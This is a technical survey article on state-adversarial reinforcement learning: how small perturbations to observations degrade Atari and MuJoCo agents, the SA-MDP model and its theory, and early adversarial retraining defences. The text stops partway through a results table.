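# State-Adversarial Training of Reinforcement Learning Policies Against Perturbed Observations

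## Reinforcement learning agents and attacks on their observations

State-adversarial training is a family of methods for training reinforcement learning agents to keep working when someone tampers with their observations. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Such agents play video games, control simulated robots and have driven real cars, and most now use a neural network to turn images or sensor readings into actions. In 2017, several research groups showed that tiny, deliberately chosen changes to these inputs could make a well-trained agent play very badly, even though the game itself had not changed. Researchers have since proposed many ways to train agents to withstand such changes, but they disagree about which of them work.

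### Agents, policies and returns

The usual mathematical model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. At each time step, the agent takes an action a in state s, and the environment gives a reward and moves to a new state s′ with probability p(s′|s, a). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The model also assumes that the observation reveals the state of the environment completely, so that one symbol can stand for both (Murphy, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning*), but an attack on observations breaks this assumption.

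A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state; a deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state. The return is the sum of rewards over time, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 100 steps ahead counts for about 37 percent of an immediate one. Agents learn to maximize this discounted sum, but researchers usually report the undiscounted sum over one episode, which is one full run of the task. The natural return is the undiscounted sum without an attack, and the return under attack is the same sum under a specified attack.

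Two functions measure how good a situation is under a given policy. The value function $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state s onward. The action-value function, or Q-function, is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\;a_0=a\Big]$$

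The agent can use the Q-function to find the best action, and an attacker can use it to find the most damaging one.

Four learning algorithms recur in this literature, and *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) summarizes them. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the Q-value of every available action and takes the highest, which works when there are only a few actions, such as joystick moves. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) handles continuous actions, such as motor torques. An actor network outputs an action, a critic network estimates its Q-value, and training adjusts the actor to raise that estimate. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) learns a randomized policy and limits how far each update can change it. Soft actor-critic (SAC) adds a bonus for randomness in the choice of actions, which encourages exploration.

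PPO is an on-policy algorithm, so it learns only from experience the current policy has just collected, then discards it. DQN, DDPG and SAC are off-policy algorithms, which store old experience in a buffer and reuse it. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), on-policy training is usually more stable, while off-policy training needs less data.

### What the attacker changes

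*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem with a car that has a faulty position reading. Suppose the car plans its route from GPS, and an attacker shifts the reading two meters to the left. The policy then computes the steering for the wrong position, and the car may hit a wall. The car's actual position is the true state s, and the shifted reading is the observation ŝ. The policy chooses its action based on ŝ, but the environment applies that action in s. The attacker can therefore do harm only through the agent's own actions, and the most it can do in a given state is trigger the worst action that the policy would take on any observation the attacker is allowed to show.

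Perturbing observations is a separate problem from changing the dynamics (a robot's mass, the friction of the floor), the actions before they reach the motors, or the rewards. The benchmark suite *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) lists disruptions of state, action, reward and dynamics as distinct settings.

An attacker who could show the agent anything at all could simply blind it, so researchers restrict the attacker to a perturbation set B(s) of observations close to the true state. The usual choice is an ℓ∞ ball with a radius ε, the budget:

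$$B(s)=\{\hat s:\ \|\hat s-s\|_\infty\le\epsilon\},\qquad \|x\|_\infty=\max_i|x_i|$$

The attacker may change every coordinate of the observation at once, each by at most ε. The formal model built on this set of allowed perturbations, an ℓ∞ ball, is the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). The ℓ∞ ball was still the common assumption in 2025, when Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues adopted it in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, citing its use in most related research.

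Attackers also differ in what they know about the agent. A white-box attacker has the agent's network, including its weights, and can compute how the output changes with each input. A black-box attacker doesn't have the weights and has to do without them, for instance by training a substitute network on the same task.

The simplest white-box attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which came from research on image classifiers. Its logic is easiest to see on a linear function $g(x)=w^\top x$. If each coordinate may move by at most ε, the largest increase comes from moving every coordinate by the full ε in the direction of its weight's sign, and g then rises by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$. That sum has one term for every input. An agent that takes in four stacked game frames of 84 × 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs, so changes too small to notice in any one pixel can add up to a large change in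 the output. A neural network is not linear, but FGSM treats it as linear around the current input and takes a single step:

$$\hat s=s+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{s}J(\theta,s,y)\big)$$

Here θ denotes the network's weights and J is a loss that grows as the network's output moves away from a target y. In an attack on a policy, y is the action the agent currently prefers, so increasing J pushes the agent away from that action. A DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, and most infinitesimal changes to the input do not change that choice, so the gradient is zero. The attacker therefore converts the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax function and differentiates those.

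Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient at each one:

$$\hat s^{\,k+1}=\Pi_{B(s)}\Big[\hat s^{\,k}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\hat s}J(\theta,\hat s^{\,k},y)\big)\Big],\qquad \hat s^{\,0}=s$$

The projection Π moves the result back into B(s) whenever a step leaves it. For an ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each coordinate to within ε of its true value. One step with α = ε is equivalent to FGSM. Additional steps require more computation but let the attack follow curvature that FGSM does not account for.

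When actions are continuous, the attacker can replace J with the critic and search for the observation ŝ that minimizes $Q(s,\pi(\hat s))$. The first argument has to be the true state. A 2018 attack by Pattanaik and colleagues used the perturbed observation for both arguments, so it evaluated the action as if the false state were real. Zhang and colleagues found that the corrected attack is more successful.

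### The first attacks

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, ran the first broad test of attacks on trained agents. They trained agents on four Atari games (Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders) with DQN and two on-policy algorithms, TRPO and A3C. They kept up to three of the best policies for each combination of game and algorithm, and applied FGSM to every frame. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a perturbation budget of ε = 0.001 cut the return by half or more in many cases. One gray level of an ordinary 8-bit image is 1/255, or about 0.004, so saving the attacked frame as such an image would erase the perturbation. The result is striking evidence of how sensitive neural networks can be, but the attack is a little artificial as a threat because the attacker has to change the pixel values after the camera or the game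 has produced them.

DQN agents were more vulnerable than the others. Huang and colleagues also tried limiting the total change instead of the change per pixel. This attack did the most damage by changing a few pixels a lot. In Pong, it added a fake ball below the real one. In their black-box tests, they computed the perturbation on one policy and applied it to another. The attack was weaker when the two policies came from different training runs, and weaker still when they came from different algorithms, but it still lowered the return considerably in most games.

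A month earlier, Behzadan and Munir (2017) had shown in *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks* that a DQN learning Pong was vulnerable to perturbed frames. Their attacker used a replica of the DQN and interfered during training to make the agent learn a policy the attacker had chosen. The defenses in the SA-MDP tradition mostly address attacks after training, when the weights no longer change.

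Huang's attack treats each frame as a separate image to misclassify, but a wrong move in a game matters more at some moments than at others. Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*, tested the effect of timing on an A3C agent playing Pong. They attacked only when the agent's own value function, computed on the clean frame, exceeded a threshold, which tends to happen just before the agent scores. This perturbed about 120 frames per episode and did far more harm than perturbing every tenth frame, which came to about 125. Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it on the frames in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. Random noise of up to 0.02 per pixel barely affected the agent, while FGSM succeeded at levels an order of magnitude lower than noise needed. These results come from a short workshop paper that tested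 one game and one algorithm.

Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, gave the timing idea a wider test, on five Atari games with both A3C and DQN agents. Their rule looks at how strongly the agent prefers its best action to its worst:

$$c(s)=\max_a \pi(a|s)-\min_a \pi(a|s)$$

When c(s) is near zero, the choice of action hardly matters, as in Pong while the ball is far from the paddle. When c(s) exceeds a threshold, the attacker perturbs the frame so that the agent takes its least preferred action. On average, attacking 25 percent of the time steps lowered the return as much as attacking all of them.

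The same paper introduced an "enchanting" attack, which steers the agent toward a state the attacker has chosen. A video-prediction network forecasts where a sequence of actions would lead, a planner searches for a sequence that ends near that state, and the attacker perturbs each frame so the agent takes the next action in the plan. The attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time in three of the five games, over horizons of up to 40 steps. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the forecasts were poor.

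Both timing rules are shortcuts for a harder problem, in which the attacker chooses the moments and the perturbations together to minimize the return. Lin and colleagues formulated this problem but concluded that they could not solve it directly, because an episode of L steps allows $2^L$ schedules, even without counting the choice of perturbations. Later attackers that learn by reinforcement learning came closer to solving it.

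### The standard test beds

Two groups of tasks have become standard. The first is Atari, with ε = 1/255, which lets an attack change each pixel by at most one gray level. Returns are game scores, so their meaning differs between games. In Pong, the return is the difference in points and runs from −21 to +21. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2020 that an ordinary DQN scored 21 in Pong without an attack and −21 under a ten-step PGD attack. The same attack reduced the score from 34 to 0 in Freeway and from 1,308 to 56 in BankHeist.

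The second group consists of walking and running robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The agent receives joint angles, velocities and similar quantities instead of images, and it outputs torques. The budget applies to normalized states, which the software typically computes by subtracting each coordinate's running average and dividing by its standard deviation. A budget of 0.075 is thus 7.5 percent of a coordinate's standard deviation, whether that coordinate is a height in meters or a rotation speed in radians per second.

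The table gives the budgets and the results for ordinary PPO agents, averaged over 50 episodes. The results come from *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021). The critic attack is a gradient attack guided by the agent's critic.

| Task | Coordinates observed | ε | Natural return | Return under random noise | Return under critic attack |
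|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 11 | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,464 |
| Walker2d | 17 | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 3,424 |
| HalfCheetah | 17 | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 5,761 |
| Ant | 111 | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 4,934 |

The scale of these returns follows from the reward rules, which the open-source library Gymnasium documents. In *Hopper*, a one-legged robot earns 1 point for every time step it stays upright, plus its forward speed in meters per second, minus a small penalty for large torques. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps of 0.008 seconds. A return of about 3,200 therefore means that the robot stayed up for the full eight seconds and covered some 17 or 18 meters. A robot that stood still without falling would get about 1,000, so a return of a few hundred normally means an early fall. The episode ends as soon as the torso tilts by more than 0.2 radians or drops below 0.7 meters, so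 a single stumble can make the agent lose all the reward it had yet to earn.

The two-legged runner in Gymnasium's *Half Cheetah* gets no reward for staying upright. Every episode lasts the full 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds, and a return of 7,117 means the runner covered at least 350 meters. Running backward earns negative reward, so an attacker can push the return well below zero.

The same return can therefore be excellent on one robot and poor on another. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark library, uses reference returns for a random policy and an expert: −20 and 3,234 on Hopper, 2 and 4,592 on Walker2d, and −280 and 12,135 on HalfCheetah. On that scale, the PPO agents in the table are close to expert level on Hopper and Walker2d but well short of it on HalfCheetah.

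Results on Ant, a four-legged robot, need more care to compare than those on the other tasks, because both the attacker's budget and the observation have varied. In their 2020 experiments with DDPG, Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 0.2 on Ant instead of 0.15. The 111 coordinates in the table include contact forces on the robot's body. Version 4 of the task left those forces out by default. Version 5, in Gymnasium's *Ant*, restored them but dropped six entries that were always zero, which leaves 105 coordinates. Two papers that both report "Ant at 0.15" can therefore have tested somewhat different problems.

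The last two columns of the table show that the critic attack left the agent with a higher return than random noise did on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, though the large spread between episodes on Walker2d makes the gap there uncertain. This is probably because PPO learns V and not Q. The attacker therefore has to look for an observation to which the critic assigns a low value, and that observation may not lead the agent to a bad action in the true state.

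## The state-adversarial Markov decision process

An agent can look safer than it is when it is tested against only one weak attack, such as the critic attack. A theory of robustness therefore needs to define the strongest attack. Zhang and colleagues did this in 2020 with the SA-MDP, which researchers still build on. In this model, the strongest attack on a fixed agent is fairly easy to compute for small problems. The best agent is much harder to find, and in one natural sense it may not exist.

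### The model

An SA-MDP adds one element to an ordinary MDP:

$$(\mathcal S,\ \mathcal A,\ B,\ R,\ p,\ \gamma)$$

The states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor have their usual meaning, and R(s, a, s′) is the reward for moving from s to s′ by action a. The new element B assigns a perturbation set B(s) to each state. The attacker is a function ν that picks one observation ν(s) from B(s). Each time step has four stages:

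1. The environment is in the true state $s_t$, which the attacker sees.
2. The attacker shows the agent the observation $\hat s_t=\nu(s_t)$.
3. The agent draws an action $a_t$ from $\pi(\cdot|\hat s_t)$.
4. The environment moves to $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)$ and pays the reward $R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})$.

The false observation enters only in stage 3. This separates the SA-MDP from two older models of reinforcement learning against an opponent. In a robust MDP, the agent sees the true state, and the opponent chooses the transition probabilities. This model suits uncertainty about physical properties such as a robot's mass or leg length. In a two-player Markov game, both players see the true state, and the opponent's moves change it.

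Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker has no memory and always shows the same observation in the same state. Most attacks at the time fit this description because they computed each perturbation from the current input and a network with fixed weights.

Later papers still use this model. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) derives its own robustness bounds for the same six-part model. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) uses the same interaction but allows the learning update to use the true state during training, while the deployed agent sees only the observation.

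### The strongest attack on a fixed policy

When the policy π and the attacker ν are both fixed, the agent in state s takes action a with probability π(a|ν(s)). The policy and attacker are then equivalent to a single ordinary policy, and the standard equations give its value. A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues called this result "absolutely trivial".

The more useful result concerns the optimal attacker, which chooses observations to minimize the policy's expected return. Let $\tilde V^{\pi}(s)$ be the worst-case value, meaning the expected return from s if the optimal attacker acts from then on. It satisfies a Bellman equation, which expresses the value of a state through the values of the states that can follow it:

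$$\tilde V^{\pi}(s)=\min_{\hat s\in B(s)}\ \sum_{a}\pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\tilde V^{\pi}(s')\Big]$$

The equation has the same form as the one for an optimal policy in an ordinary MDP, but with a minimum over observations in place of a maximum over actions. Because the equation includes the value of the next state, the attacker may pass up the action that does the most immediate harm in order to steer the agent toward a state where it can do more.

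To solve the equation, one starts with any guess for the values, computes the right-hand side for every state, and repeats with the results as the next guess. This converges because the right-hand side is a contraction, meaning it brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in every state. For a given observation, the right-hand side averages the next-state values, so the two averages also differ by at most d, and the discount factor reduces this to γd. Taking the minimum can't widen the gap, because if two functions differ by at most γd everywhere, so do their smallest values. Each round therefore multiplies the largest possible error by γ, and the equation has exactly one solution. At γ = 0.99, reducing an error of 100 to 0.01 takes at most 917 rounds.

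The attacker itself faces an ordinary MDP. Its states are the true states, its actions are the observations in B(s), and its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed. The agent becomes part of the attacker's environment:

$$\hat p(s'|s,\hat s)=\sum_a \pi(a|\hat s)\,p(s'|s,a),\qquad \hat r(s,\hat s)=-\sum_a\pi(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,R(s,a,s')$$

Zhang and colleagues kept the attacker inside B(s) by giving every other observation a reward so low that no later gain could make up for it.

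Standard facts about MDPs now apply to the attacker. A single attacker is optimal in every state, and it needs neither randomness nor memory. Restricting the attacker to deterministic, memoryless strategies therefore doesn't weaken it when the agent is also memoryless. The attacker can also learn by trial and error without the agent's weights, because it only has to show the agent observations and see the resulting rewards. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) uses the same construction for attackers with other aims, such as maximizing a safety cost.

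This also avoids the exponential number of possible attack schedules that had stopped Lin and colleagues, because the Bellman equation is solved over individual states instead of sequences of states. If B(s) contains s itself, the attacker can leave the observation unchanged, so the solution also determines when to attack, provided the number of attacks is unlimited.

McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* that an optimal attack can be computed in time polynomial in the size of the problem. Their proof covers attacks on any combination of states, observations, actions and rewards. It also covers agents with finite memory, but the attacker then has to track what the agent remembers, and the size of the problem includes the agent's full table of responses to every possible history.

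*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) instead describes the search for the optimal attacker as NP-hard, a label for problems with no known polynomial-time solution. The two claims probably concern different problems. McMahan and colleagues assume a finite list of observations, but an ℓ∞ ball around a robot's state contains infinitely many, and finding the worst of them for a neural network is itself hard. In practice, attacks on neural networks only approximate the optimal attacker.

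### Why there may be no best policy

In an ordinary MDP, the agent can pick the best action for each state separately, which gives a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state. In an SA-MDP, the attacker can show the same observation in several true states, so a memoryless agent must respond to all of them in the same way. Zhang and colleagues worked out the consequences in an example with three states and two actions.

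Action A1 leaves the agent where it is. Action A2 moves it from S1 to S2, from S2 to S3, and from S3 back to S1. The agent earns 1 for taking A2 in S1 and for taking A1 in S2 or S3, and nothing otherwise. The published list of transitions contains misprints, but the published values fit the transitions given here. The attacker may show the agent any of the three states at any time. With γ = 0.99, an agent that earns 1 at every step has a value of 100.

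Without an attacker, the best policy takes A2 in S1 and A1 in the other two states, which gives a value of 100 in every state. If the attacker shows S2 when the true state is S1, and S1 when the true state is S2 or S3, the agent takes the wrong action at every step and earns no reward. The table gives the values of this policy and four others under the optimal attacker.

| Policy | Starting in S1 | Starting in S2 | Starting in S3 |
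|---|---|---|---|
| A2 in S1, A1 in S2 and S3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always A1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always A2 | 33.67 | 33.00 | 33.33 |
| A1 or A2 with equal probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| A1 with probability 0.8 | 59 | 61 | 60 |

There are eight deterministic policies, and six of them use both actions. All six have value zero, because the attacker can always show an observation that triggers the wrong action. The other two always take the same action, so the attacker can't mislead them, but they earn little or nothing from at least one starting state. A policy that chooses by flipping a fair coin also ignores its observations, and it has a value of 50 from every starting state. No deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin-flip policy in all three states.

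The same NeurIPS reviewer found this unsurprising, because randomizing often helps in a game against an opponent. The coin's advantage over always taking A1 also depends on the starting state. Always taking A1 is worth twice as much as the coin in S2 and S3, and if the three starting states are equally likely, it averages about 67, compared with 50 for the coin.

Even when random policies are allowed, no memoryless policy is best in every state. To get 100 from S2 and S3, the agent must earn 1 at every step, so it must always take A1, whatever it observes. If any observation sometimes led to A2, the attacker would show that one. But an agent that always takes A1 gets 0 from S1, where the fair coin gets 50. The last row of the table, which extends the published calculation, is for a biased coin that beats the fair one from every starting state but still falls well short of 100 from S2 and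 S3.

The difficulty comes partly from requiring one policy to be best from every starting state. McMahan and colleagues instead define the agent's problem using known probabilities for the starting states, which gives each policy a single expected return. A later, more restricted version of the SA-MDP does have a policy that is best in every state.

### What memory adds

Zhang and colleagues showed in 2021 that if the attacker stays fixed while the agent adapts to it, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). In a POMDP, the agent sees only an observation whose probability depends on the hidden state. Here, that probability is the chance that the attacker shows ŝ when the true state is s.

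The best policy in a POMDP generally depends on the history of observations and actions, because the latest observation usually leaves out some of what the agent could know about the true state. The agent can use this history to narrow down the true state and keep track of the remaining possibilities in a belief, which is a set of possible states or a probability distribution over them.

Memory makes a large difference even in the three-state example. If the agent knows that it starts in S1, it can take A2 once and A1 from then on, which earns 1 at every step no matter what the attacker shows. It only has to remember whether it has already moved. No memoryless policy can get 100 from S1, because it would have to take A2 in S1 and A1 in S2 while the attacker shows it the same observation in both.

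Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on a gridworld, a small map on which the agent moves one cell at a time. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, and each encounter with a trap gives a reward of −1. The researchers computed the agent's policy with a standard planning method and stored it as a lookup table, so it involved no neural network. Without an attack, the agent reached the target easily. The attacker could shift the agent's observed position by one cell up, down, left or right. Under the optimal attack, the agent ran into a trap repeatedly and never reached the target. Zhang and colleagues give its reward as −∞, which must be the undiscounted sum, because with their discount factor γ = 0.9 the discounted return could not fall below −10.

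They concluded that agents can fail under attack for two reasons. A neural network may give the wrong output for a slightly altered input, as image classifiers do. The policy itself can also be easy to exploit, as the gridworld agent's was, and a more reliable network would not fix that.

The researchers then held the attacker fixed and solved the resulting POMDP with SARSOP. This produced a controller with eight internal states, which serve as a small memory, and the controller earned a nearly perfect reward. That is good evidence that memory helps, but the solver had planned against this particular attacker. A new attacker computed against the controller could do more damage.

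A reliable defense has to account for that response. McMahan and colleagues therefore treat the problem as a Stackelberg game, in which the agent commits to a policy and the attacker then chooses the optimal attack on it. The agent seeks the policy that earns the most reward under that attack. They prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard, including when neither side can use memory. One reason is that planning against a single known attack already requires solving a POMDP.

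The difficulty is specific to attacks on observations. McMahan and colleagues show how to compute an optimal defense in polynomial time when the agent sees the true state and the attacker, who can change only states, actions or rewards, aims to minimize the agent's return.

One illustration of attack and defense used a 10 × 10 grid with lava in some cells. The agent had 20 steps to cross from one corner to the opposite one, earned 1 for each step at the goal and lost 20 each time it entered lava. The attacker could act only in two regions, at the top right and the bottom left. The ordinary optimal route earned 3 without an attack, but it passed through the top-right region, where an optimal attack on the agent's observations reduced the return to −100. The defended agent still earned 3 by taking an equally short path between the two regions. Because this path avoided both regions, the agent's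 reaction to false observations did not matter.

### A bound on the lost return

Since the best policy is so hard to find, it is useful to know how much a given policy can lose. Zhang and colleagues derived a limit from how much the policy's action probabilities change within B(s). They measured the change by the total variation distance:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_a|P(a)-Q(a)|$$

The distance is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no action in common. If a car brakes with probability 0.9 on the true observation and 0.7 on a perturbed one, and accelerates otherwise, the distance is 0.2. Let δ be the largest distance between π(·|s) and π(·|ŝ) over all states s and all observations ŝ in B(s), and let $R_{\max}$ be the largest absolute reward in a single step. In its corrected form, the bound is:

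$$\max_s\big[V^{\pi}(s)-\tilde V^{\pi}(s)\big]\ \le\ \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\delta$$

The proof starts from the fact that an attacked agent behaves like an unattacked agent with a different policy, π′(a|s) = π(a|ν\*(s)), where ν\* is the optimal attacker. In every state, the two policies are at most δ apart. Zhang and colleagues could therefore use an inequality that Achiam and colleagues had proved in 2017 for the difference in return between any two policies. It splits the loss into two parts:

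- **Worse actions:** In the states that the unattacked agent would visit, the change in action probabilities lowers the expected reward by at most $2\delta R_{\max}$ per step. Summed over time with discounting, this comes to at most $2\delta R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$.
- **Different states:** Different actions also lead the agent to different states, where it may earn less. A change at one step can affect every later reward, and the attacker can cause such a change at every step. This part is at most $2\gamma\delta R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$.

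The two parts add up to the bound above, but the constant in the 2020 paper was $2\big[1+\gamma/(1-\gamma)^2\big]R_{\max}$. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, traced the error to a missing factor of 1/(1−γ) in the part for worse actions. Others had already repeated it, including *Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023), which has √2 in place of the leading 2 because it measures the change in the policy by KL divergence instead. The correction matters little in practice, since at γ = 0.99 it raises the constant only from 19,802 to 20,000 times $R_{\max}$.

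A NeurIPS reviewer had asked in 2020 whether the term with $(1-\gamma)^2$ was really necessary or whether 1−γ would do. A simple example shows that the square is necessary. Imagine an agent that earns $R_{\max}$ at every step as long as it acts safely. A single unsafe action costs it $R_{\max}$ and traps it in a state where it loses $R_{\max}$ at every later step. The agent always acts safely on the true observation, but on one false observation that the attacker may show, it acts unsafely with probability δ. If the attacker shows that observation every time, the agent loses:

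$$\frac{2\,\delta\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)\,\big(1-\gamma(1-\delta)\big)}$$

At γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.001, this loss is about 18.2 times $R_{\max}$, close to the bound of 20. For very small δ, the loss exceeds the limit published in 2020, so the original theorem was false as stated. If the agent could recover after each unsafe action, it would lose only 0.2 times $R_{\max}$. The bound is therefore realistic for tasks in which one mistake is final, such as when a robot's fall ends the episode, but far too pessimistic when the agent can recover.

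The bound is of little use as a guarantee at the usual discount factor of γ = 0.99. Every value then lies between −100$R_{\max}$ and 100$R_{\max}$, so no two values can differ by more than 200$R_{\max}$. With a constant of 20,000$R_{\max}$, the bound is tighter than this limit only when δ is below 0.01. To guarantee a loss of at most 10$R_{\max}$, a tenth of the highest possible value, δ must be no more than 0.0005.

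These requirements are strict. If a policy adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to a motor's torque, δ stays below 0.01 only if no allowed perturbation shifts the average torque by more than about 0.025σ. The requirements are even stricter for a deterministic policy. Any change of action makes the distance 1, so the bound is informative only if no allowed perturbation changes the action in any state.

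The bound does show that the attacker has no power when δ is zero, as with the coin-flipping agent, and that the possible loss shrinks in proportion to δ. This is a reason to penalize changes in the policy within B(s) during training. According to Andam and colleagues, earlier methods generally leave the constant out of the training objective because it is so large that it would put too much weight on robustness. Researchers instead choose the weight of the penalty by trial and error.

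Andam and colleagues proved a more useful version of the bound, which replaces the largest distance over all states with an average over the states that the unattacked agent visits. Suppose an attacker can completely change the agent's action in one visited state out of a thousand and has no effect in the others. The largest distance is 1, so the original bound allows a loss of 20,000 times $R_{\max}$. The average is 0.001, which limits the loss to 20 times $R_{\max}$. The average is also closer to what training can measure, because training only samples states that the agent visits.

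Neither version guarantees that the agent performs well, because both limit only the difference between its returns with and without an attack. In the three-state example, the agent that always takes A1 gets the same return with or without an attack, but that return is zero when it starts from S1. Another NeurIPS reviewer asked what would happen if a good policy had to change sharply between neighboring states. A car heading for an obstacle, for instance, may need to steer left from one position and right from another a few centimeters away. If the attacker can make one position look like the other, an agent with a small δ has to act almost the same way in both, and may then hit the obstacle even without an attack.

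## The view that agents should be retrained on attacked observations

The bound on the lost return is smaller for policies whose actions change little when the observation moves within B(s), but it doesn't provide a way to train them. The first researchers who tried to defend agents borrowed adversarial training from image classification. This method attacks a network during training and trains it on the attacked inputs. The plain version mostly failed on Atari games and simulated robots, and the versions that worked also changed what the network learns from an attacked input.

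### The method and its appeal

An image classifier learns from images x with known labels y. Adversarial training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest loss under the worst perturbation of each image:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}J(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

In practice, FGSM or PGD approximates the inner maximum for each batch of images, and an ordinary training step then lowers the loss on the perturbed batch. The same approach is attractive for reinforcement learning because it adds only a few gradient computations and leaves the learning algorithm and the deployed agent unchanged. An agent that sees attacked observations during training should learn from its rewards to cope with them.

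However, a perturbed photograph of a cat keeps its label when an image classifier is trained on it, and perturbing it does not affect the other images. A reinforcement learning agent learns from the rewards for its actions instead of from labels, so an attacked observation that changes an action also changes which states the agent visits and what it learns from next.

### Early experiments

Behzadan and Munir (2017), in *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, retrained DQN agents on Pong and Breakout as follows:

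1. The agent trains normally until its average return is close to its best.
2. From then on, the attacker perturbs each observation with probability p. It applies FGSM to the agent's current weights with ε = 0.004, or about one gray level.
3. The agent chooses an action based on what it sees, and the game responds from its true state with the true score.
4. The agent stores this experience, including any perturbed frames, in its replay buffer.
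5. DQN draws random batches from the buffer and updates the weights with its usual loss.

At p = 0.2 and p = 0.4, the return fell and then recovered. At p = 0.8 and p = 1, it did not recover during the experiment. The recovered agents played almost as well as ordinary agents when there was no attack, and better when FGSM perturbed every frame. Zhang and colleagues report that the Pong score improved from −21 to −5, which is still a loss.

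Kos and Song retrained their A3C agent on Pong, perturbing every frame with either FGSM or random noise. A3C is on-policy, so it used no replay buffer. Both kinds of retraining made the agent more resistant to FGSM, including perturbations larger than those used in training. Neither team tested its retrained agents against a multi-step attack such as PGD.

Mandlekar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Adversarially Robust Policy Learning*, adapted the method to simulated robots trained with TRPO. They used the full gradient instead of its sign because the coordinates of a robot's state measure different physical quantities, so a step of equal size in each makes little sense. Their perturbations pushed the policy toward large torques, which can make a robot unstable. Training converged only when they gradually raised the frequency of attacks. Results varied so much between training runs that they trained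 15 agents of each type and reported the one with the best learning curve. They published results for changes to the robot's physics and its true state, but left out those for perturbed observations for lack of space.

### The critic-gradient attack

Pattanaik, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Attacks*, argued that FGSM has the wrong goal. It makes the agent's preferred action less likely, but the agent may then take the second-best action and lose very little. They instead used the agent's own Q-function to find the worst action $a_w$ in the true state, and searched for an observation that makes this action more likely by minimizing:

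$$J(\hat s)=-\log\pi(a_w|\hat s)$$

Their attack computes the gradient of this loss and tries several random step sizes along it, each of which gives a candidate observation. For each candidate, it finds the action the agent would take and looks up that action's Q-value in the true state. It then shows the agent the candidate whose action has the lowest Q-value.

For continuous actions, the attack follows the gradient of the critic instead:

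$$\underbrace{\nabla_s Q(s,a)}_{\text{effect through the state}}+\underbrace{\nabla_s\pi(s)\,\nabla_a Q(s,a)}_{\text{effect through the action}},\qquad a=\pi(s)$$

The first term is the mistake Zhang and colleagues later corrected, since the attacker cannot change the true state. The error affected only the direction of the search, because the final comparison between candidates used the true state.

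Pattanaik and colleagues then retrained already trained agents under this attack, using double DQN on two simple control tasks and DDPG on Hopper and HalfCheetah. The retrained agents earned more reward than ordinary ones across a wide range of pole lengths, masses and other physical parameters. This is evidence that the agents were robust to changed physics, but it does not show that they could withstand attacked observations.

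### The 2020 tests

Zhang and colleagues compared retrained agents with their own methods, SA-DQN and SA-PPO, which penalize changes in the policy. The retrained agents had faced attacks on half of their training frames or steps. Zhang and colleagues attacked DQN with ten-step PGD at ε = 1/255. They attacked PPO in five ways, and the table gives the lowest of the five returns. Humanoid is a human-shaped robot with 376 observed coordinates.

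| Task | Ordinary agent, no attack | Ordinary agent, attacked | Retrained agent, no attack | Retrained agent, attacked |
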